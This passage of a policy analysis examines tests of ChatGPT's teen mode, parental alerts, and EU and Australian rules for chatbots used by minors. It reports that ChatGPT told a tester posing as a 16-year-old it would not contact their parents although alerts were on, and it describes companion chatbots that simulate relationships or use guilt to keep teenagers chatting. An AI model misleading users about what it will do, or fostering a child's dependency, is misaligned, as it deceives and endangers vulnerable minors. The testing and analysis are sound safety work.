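| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68 | 58 |
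| A general medical resource | 46 | 37 |
| A crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| At least one professional, medical resource or hotline | 77 | 74 |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88 | 78 |

The Institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals is based on the 74% figure, which excludes advice to talk to an adult. That advice appeared in 94% of replies, so at most 6% suggested neither talking to an adult nor any other help. This is much less alarming than a quarter, although a parent or teacher may not know what to do about psychosis.

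The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. Hotlines appeared in replies to about 20 fewer prompts, which is harder to dismiss as chance. They almost disappeared from replies about depression (63% to 3%) and became less common in those about suicide and self-harm (88% to 77%), but much more common in those about drugs and alcohol (4% to 58%). ChatGPT recommended help in 27 of 30 conversations about ADHD in which the experts thought none was necessary.

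Before the launch, nearly all replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, often to check for immediate danger, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. Replies also became about half as long, but their reading level rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth grade, so a 13-year-old could find them harder to understand.

The overall rating depends heavily on the Institute's minimum of 95% for detecting severe harms. ChatGPT fell below that minimum on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. The rating mostly reflects failures to direct teenagers to help, since ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or eating disorders in these tests. ChatGPT had also missed the minimum before the teen mode launched, so the rating does not mean the teen mode is worse overall than what it replaced. The tests also did not measure whether teenagers in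 crisis would be better off without ChatGPT.

### Alerts on new and established accounts

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers opened more than a dozen free accounts for teenagers and linked each to a parent before chatting. They posed as four teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who was self-harming and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, although every conversation contained explicit disclosures and some included requests for a suicide plan.

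Accounts that the testers used for longer produced four alerts in total:

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that warranted help | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis disclosure | Within an hour of testing the topic |

One alert can cover many messages, so four alerts for 792 serious prompts does not mean a success rate of 0.5%. But the alerts did not show when the conversation had taken place, and no more followed as the testers continued to discuss suicide and eating disorders, so a parent could easily have thought the danger was over.

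The alerts seem to have become faster. Torney told Engadget that when Common Sense Media ran tests in November 2025, alerts took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came. The two alerts after the launch met OpenAI's one-hour target, but two is a very small sample.

OpenAI responded that the findings were inaccurate because most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before parental controls were fully active. It told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The Institute then checked its new accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not publish how many accounts were in each group or whether it counted the time to the start or the end of the conversation.

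This objection fully explains the missing alerts on accounts that were not yet active, but not any missing alerts on accounts that had been active throughout the conversation. It is also irrelevant to the friend-like replies, the study tools, the failure of age prediction and the missing crisis referrals.

The delay is also a flaw in itself, because a parent who links accounts after a frightening conversation will probably expect alerts that evening. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help article only after reviewing the assessment, and its page on parental controls now says activation may take "up to a few hours".

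The Institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations instead of the severity of a single message, but its evidence is weak. Established accounts had been linked for longer and contained many more disclosures, so the software had more chances to flag something. The dates also fit that conclusion poorly. The suicide alert came from testing on 28 August, three days after the second round began, and the eating-disorder alert from 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched that feature on. The account may have been older, though. A better test would be to link several new accounts, wait a day and then send one explicit message from each.

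As of 11 November, the Institute had not added a retest to its assessment. OpenAI's help pages from late November and early December describe the activation delay and additional notices about violence that are still being introduced, but do not announce a fix for the alerts that failed to arrive.

### Missed crises and false alarms

OpenAI could catch more crises by setting its software to flag more conversations, but this would also produce more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 200 of them are in crisis in a given week. A sensitive system that catches 90% of those in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find 180 teenagers in crisis and flag 998 who were not. A stricter system that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% would find 120 in crisis and flag about 100 who were not.

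Human reviewers can remove many false alarms before parents hear of them, but they can't catch a conversation that the software never flagged. The sensitive system would also give them more than five times as many cases to review. Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, doubts that OpenAI has enough staff to review chats thoroughly and wants it to publish how many chats its reviewers handle.

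The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If *p* is the probability that a teenager is in danger, *M* the cost of missing a crisis and *F* the cost of a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, OpenAI should alert a parent whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. In 2025 OpenAI said that it would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent, which implies a low threshold. If the test accounts were active, the lack of alerts suggests either a much higher threshold or a fault.

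A low threshold for alerting parents can miss more crises if it stops teenagers from confiding in ChatGPT. The Vodafone poll found that some children tell chatbots things they keep from their parents. If they expect ChatGPT to alert a parent, they may unlink their account or move to another chatbot. In the example above, if the sensitive system led 40% of the teenagers in crisis to stop talking to ChatGPT, it would catch only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the crises, fewer than the stricter system would catch if it deterred nobody. The real size of this effect is unknown, and the October assessment did not measure it.

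The case for involving parents is fairly strong for eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents' help, though some parents contribute to the problem. She also cited a meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. If OpenAI alerted parents to every sign of disordered eating, it would have to contact a very large number of families.

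Even a correct alert could do harm. One of the Institute's invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The assessment counts the lack of an alert in her case as a failure, but alerting her father might have put her in more danger. Golin wants OpenAI to test alerts with a smaller group first to find out whether they are accurate and whether they leave teenagers better off.

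Teenagers also need to know what will happen if they confide in ChatGPT. On 17 September, it told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, although the account was linked and alerts were on. A teenager who believed this and later found out about an alert might not trust ChatGPT again. OpenAI could also let teenagers choose another adult to receive the alerts, which currently go only to the linked parent or guardian. Adults can already name a trusted contact in ChatGPT.

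## Age limits for chatbots: the expert panel and the proposed EU KIDS Act

The EU is considering a minimum age for social media, but the current proposal has no equivalent for chatbots. In July 2026, two advisers to the European Commission recommended restricting under-13s' access to risky digital services, including AI companions, until providers show that the services are safe. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would bar under-13s only from accounts on certain social media and video-sharing services. Children under 13 could still use chatbots with a parent's permission, and companies would face new rules on how chatbots behave towards minors. The proposal is not yet law, so it does not change what ChatGPT has to do now.

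### The co-chairs' report

In March 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist, and Maria Melchior, an epidemiologist, to chair a special panel on child safety online. Their main task was to advise on age restrictions for social media. The panel met three times between March and June, with different specialists at each meeting. The co-chairs presented their report on 13 July. In *Child safety online*, Fegert and Melchior (2026) take sole responsibility for the recommendations, although press accounts such as Schaefer's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (2026) attribute them to the panel.

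The report covers AI companions because the co-chairs widened its subject to "social media+", their term for services that minors may use and that have risky features or unsuitable content. The term covers app stores, some video games and AI systems that put minors' safety or development at risk, "including AI companions". The definition does not mention general assistants such as ChatGPT, but children confide in those too, so one could argue either that it covers them or that it doesn't.

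Fegert and Melchior recommend restricting providers' access to under-13s in the EU until the providers demonstrate that these services are safe by design. Member states could add restrictions for older teenagers. The co-chairs call this a precaution and say the burden of proof should lie with providers, not with regulators, parents or children.

They also write that AI has "supercharged" the risks to minors online. However, they group all these services together in their opening summary of physical health risks, which lists screen time that replaces sport and outdoor play, poorer sleep and eye strain. Those risks fit a child who scrolls through videos all evening much better than one who asks a chatbot a few questions about fractions. The risk particular to companions is emotional dependence, but few studies have followed minors who use today's chatbots, so a case for restricting companions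 has to rest mainly on precaution.

The co-chairs acknowledge that, in early results from countries with blanket age bans on social media, most minors get around the bans, though some have left risky services and spend more time on sport or with friends. Fegert and Melchior compare age limits to the ban on corporal punishment in Germany and Sweden, where attitudes took more than a generation to change. On that view, a law that many children evade can still help by changing what parents consider normal.

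### What the KIDS Act would allow at each age

The European Commission presented the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") on 17 September. According to its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, a single age limit would replace differing national rules. France and Greece, for instance, were planning a limit of 15, and Denmark was considering 16.

In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament had already called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The Commission's proposal is less strict than the resolution, and less strict on companions than the co-chairs' advice.

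| Proposal | Under 13 | 13 and 14 | 15 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, on AI companions | No access | With parental consent | With parental consent until 16 |
| Co-chairs, on AI companions | Restricted until providers show that the service is safe | Member states may restrict | Member states may restrict |
| KIDS Act, on certain social media and video services | No account | Limited account, supervised by a parent | Own account |
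| KIDS Act, on chatbots and AI companions | A parent enables and controls access | No ban; design rules apply | No ban; design rules apply |

The last row follows Galissaire, who explains that Article 14 of the proposal would require parental tools to enable and control under-13s' access to chatbots. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reports more broadly that chatbots would be "disabled by default for minors". If that is right, a 16-year-old might also need somebody to switch ChatGPT on. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a narrower rule for chatbots built into social networks, video services or games. Companies could not activate these automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them. Xinhua's wording probably reflects both this rule and the one for under-13s.

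Nothing in these accounts suggests that companies would have to admit younger children. OpenAI could keep its minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, and a 10-year-old would then still not be allowed to use it, even with a parent's permission.

The proposal covers both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Roeingh criticises the boundary between the two as hard to predict but notes that it matters little legally, because the same duties apply to both. This is an advantage, because a law that applied only to companions would lead to court disputes over whether ChatGPT counts as one. Surveys already disagree about how many children use companions, largely because they classify ChatGPT differently.

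The KIDS Act would also cover small services. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. Most companion apps also have too few users to fall under the DSA's strictest duties. According to Roeingh, the KIDS Act would exempt micro and small companies only from the duty to keep monitoring risks after launch. A start-up with a few thousand young users would still have to follow the design rules.

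The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* invited comments until 26 November and promised to summarise them for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Both must approve the law and can change it. The DSA took 22 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, the EU would adopt the KIDS Act in July 2028, although strong political interest in children's safety could speed up the process.

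### Emotional dependency and memory

Under Article 14, companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". But dependency may build up through messages that are individually harmless. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. A reviewer checking each message for dangerous content would find nothing wrong.

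The proposal does not ban warmth, so companies would have to decide when warmth becomes a simulated relationship. Some cases are fairly clear, such as a chatbot that acts hurt when a child leaves or says that nobody else understands them, but most are not. A chatbot that is always kind and agreeable can feel like a friend without calling itself one, and the same reply may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also sees a gap in the proposal because Article 14 does not expressly address training, which can produce this behaviour. The gap may matter less than it seems, since a company that has to prevent the behaviour will often have to change the training anyway.

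The memory rule would, by default, bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. Roeingh traces the reason to Recital 32, which says that lasting memory lets systems collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. For example, a chatbot could remember a girl's target weight and bring it up every week.

Forgetting can also be dangerous. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday evening that he wants to die and it has forgotten this by Tuesday, it may treat a question about painkillers as routine. The safety exception is meant for such cases, but it is awkward for privacy. A company could end up keeping the most sensitive thing a child has said while discarding that he likes football and that he struggles with fractions, even though the latter would have been useful to a homework tutor.

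### What would change for ChatGPT

ChatGPT would almost certainly count as a general conversational chatbot. The proposal would then require OpenAI to take some specific measures that it can choose whether to take under the DSA.

| Subject | Under the DSA | With the KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependency | Assess and reduce it as a systemic risk | Also avoid simulated relationships likely to create it |
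| Memory | No specific rule | No reuse of minors' earlier chats by default, except for safety |
| Risk assessment | Yearly, and before launching functions with a critical impact | Also before a chatbot goes on the market, with monitoring afterwards |
| Age checks | One of several possible measures | Required |
| Conversations without a web search | Disputed | Covered |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover |

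The row on conversations without a web search may be the most important. The KIDS Act's duties would apply to the chatbot itself, so the dispute over how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers would matter much less.

The dependency rule would also give legal force to OpenAI's own instructions for how ChatGPT should treat minors. A regulator could act if tests kept finding friend-like replies, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests did.

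One of the proposal's strongest provisions may not apply to ChatGPT, though. Xinhua reports that the Act would reverse the burden of proof for "very large online platforms", which would have to show that their services are safe for children and submit compliance plans for independent audit before introducing a service or feature. EU Child Participation's *EU Kids Act*, a Commission page for young people, also describes the duty to prove safety as applying only to very large platforms. If the Act uses "platform" in the DSA's sense, this provision would not cover ChatGPT, because it is a search engine. Article 28 of the DSA does not cover it for the same reason. The Parliament and Council could extend the provision to ChatGPT by adding search engines or chatbots to the text.

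Enforcement would build on the existing arrangements under the DSA and the AI Act. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026), Galissaire expected the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law then in preparation, to cover many of the same design practices as the KIDS Act. The Commission has since proposed it. A company that used guilt to stop a teenager from leaving a chat might eventually break several laws at once, and regulators would have to agree on who handles the case.

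### Can a company prove that its chatbot is safe?

Supporters want companies to provide the proof because companies have the data. A parent can't see how often ChatGPT mishandles a disclosure of self-harm, and a regulator may learn of it only after a death. Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, calls the KIDS Act "a necessary step". The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to put companion and general chatbots under one set of rules. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, also wants the protections to be clearly defined and independently verified.

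The objection is that nobody has said what would count as proof. After the co-chairs' report, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asked whether the Commission would demand zero risk and, if not, how much risk it would accept. A program that can write almost anything cannot be free of risk, so the law or the regulators will need to set a threshold.

For harmful replies, a company could meet such a threshold by testing. Suppose that each reply has an independent probability *r* of being harmful. The probability of seeing no harmful reply in *n* tests is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the company needs a clean run long enough to satisfy

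(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3 / *r*

To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies to questions about self-harm are harmful, a company would need to test about 3,000 replies and find none harmful. A company the size of OpenAI could easily do this. The result would still depend on the choice of questions, as in the *Fake Friend* test, so an auditor should choose them and keep them secret from the company.

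Emotional dependency is far harder to test. It develops over weeks or months, so the same standard would require following around 3,000 children for that long and finding none that the chatbot had made dependent. The company would also need a comparison group, since some lonely children would become dependent on something else. No company could finish such a study before releasing each new model, and it would be unethical to expose thousands of children to a product to see whether it harms them.

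Regulators will probably have to accept indirect evidence, such as how a chatbot responds when a child says goodbye or mentions having no friends. Relying on such evidence would be reasonable for the worst designs, but it cannot show that a warm, well-behaved chatbot is safe for a lonely 12-year-old to talk to every night for a year.

### Parents as gatekeepers

Galissaire asks why the Commission would ban under-13s from certain social networks but let them use AI companions with a parent's permission. She accepts that the risks differ but wants evidence for the different treatment. Her own evidence comes from the June 2026 YouGov survey of French children and parents, which the think tank interface commissioned.

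Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their child did. If the two samples are comparable, the parents of more than a third of the weekly users did not know. Sixteen per cent of the age group regularly used AI companions, although most such services do not allow under-13s. Of those who used generative AI, 14% confided in it.

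These results show that many parents are currently poorly placed to supervise. Only 32% felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with generative AI, and 42% said they had no support. The proposal relies on parents to supervise and could partly help them do so, because a parent who has to enable a chatbot at least learns that the child wants to use it, but the parent would still not know what the child says to it. Galissaire concludes that the main responsibility should stay with the companies, which fits the design rules better than the permission rule.

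In the American debate, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, argues that good parental control tools account for differences between families better than bans or sweeping age restrictions. A parent might allow a mature 12-year-old to practise French with a chatbot but not to have a virtual boyfriend. A ban on all chatbots would prevent both, even though schoolwork is among children's most common uses of AI.

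Parental permission is least suitable for children who need help because of their parents. In an open letter published before the proposal, AGJ, a German child and youth welfare association, pointed out that children in poverty, with disabilities or without parental care may face greater risks online while also relying on digital spaces to find support. An 11-year-old whose father is violent can hardly ask him for permission to talk to a chatbot about it. A helpline would be better for her than an AI companion, but she may find the helpline through a chatbot. The law could let chatbots give crisis contacts to any child, with or without parental permission.

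The Commission's 2026 consultation also heard from 4,786 children, though they do not represent all children. Their answers help show what worries children, but not what share of all children would accept an age limit. The later call for feedback on the proposal was even less likely to reach a cross-section of children because, according to EU Child Participation, they needed an email account and perhaps an adult's help to respond.

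The French survey covered a broader group. Of the teenagers familiar with generative AI, 89% named at least one benefit, but many also said they spent more time on it than they would like, including 59% of those who used companions and 45% of those who used general-purpose tools. The survey's overall figure, 92% who said this about at least one tool, is hard to reconcile with these unless most teenagers use several kinds, so the separate figures are safer to rely on. They suggest that teenagers may welcome limits on how chatbots hold their attention, even if they would oppose losing access.

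### Age checks, privacy and evasion

A rule for under-13s works only if companies know which users are under 13. According to Xinhua, the KIDS Act would require online services and app stores to introduce age assurance. One option is the EU's own age-verification app, which the Commission says can work without retaining identity documents or biometric data.

This would be better for privacy than OpenAI's age prediction, but adults would still have to prove their age. Someone without a recent phone or suitable documents might find it harder to prove their age than a determined teenager would find it to fake theirs. The European Parliament insists that age checks must be accurate and protect minors' privacy, and that they do not relieve companies of responsibility for safe design.

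A 12-year-old who evades an age limit by borrowing a parent's account gets the adult version of the chatbot, without the alerts or the restrictions on role play. If a strict ban leads more children to do this, some of them will be worse off than under a rule that lets them use a version for minors. Fegert and Melchior describe evasion on social media, and chatbots may be harder to police. A child on a social network needs friends to be there too, but can have a conversation with any chatbot, including one from a small foreign company that ignores EU law.

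Some critics worry instead about the proposal's effect on European companies. The day after the Commission presented it, Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) suggested it could put Europe further behind the United States in AI. OpenAI already has parental controls and age prediction, while a small European rival would have to build or buy them. But American companies would face the same rules in Europe, and one EU-wide law is cheaper to follow than 27 national ones. The rules would probably burden small companion apps most, some of which now have hardly any safeguards.

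### Australia's codes

Australia already has binding codes for chatbots. Industry associations drafted them, and eSafety made them enforceable by registering them, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Since 9 March 2026, the codes have required chatbot services to keep age-restricted material, such as sexual content and content that encourages self-harm, from children. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media is set by a separate law.

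The Australian codes restrict what a chatbot may show a child, while Article 14 of the KIDS Act would also restrict how the chatbot relates to the child. A companion that tells a 12-year-old it misses her could comply with the codes' rules on sexual and self-harm material and still violate Article 14. The Australian approach is easier to enforce, because a tester can ask for forbidden material and record the reply. Article 14 more directly addresses what worries people about companions, but regulators would have to judge the chatbot's whole relationship with a child.

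Character.AI's removal of chat for under-18s and Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia are early signs of compliance. However, eSafety was questioning both companies before the codes took effect, so the codes may not be the only cause. These changes also don't show how many children have moved to other services or lied about their age.

eSafety's survey of children can't answer that either. It ran in February and March 2026, so much of it predates the codes, and most of its questions asked whether something had ever happened. If eSafety repeated its question about the past four weeks, it could find out whether fewer children now use companion apps. It would also need to ask about assistants, in case the children who left Character.AI now role-play with ChatGPT.
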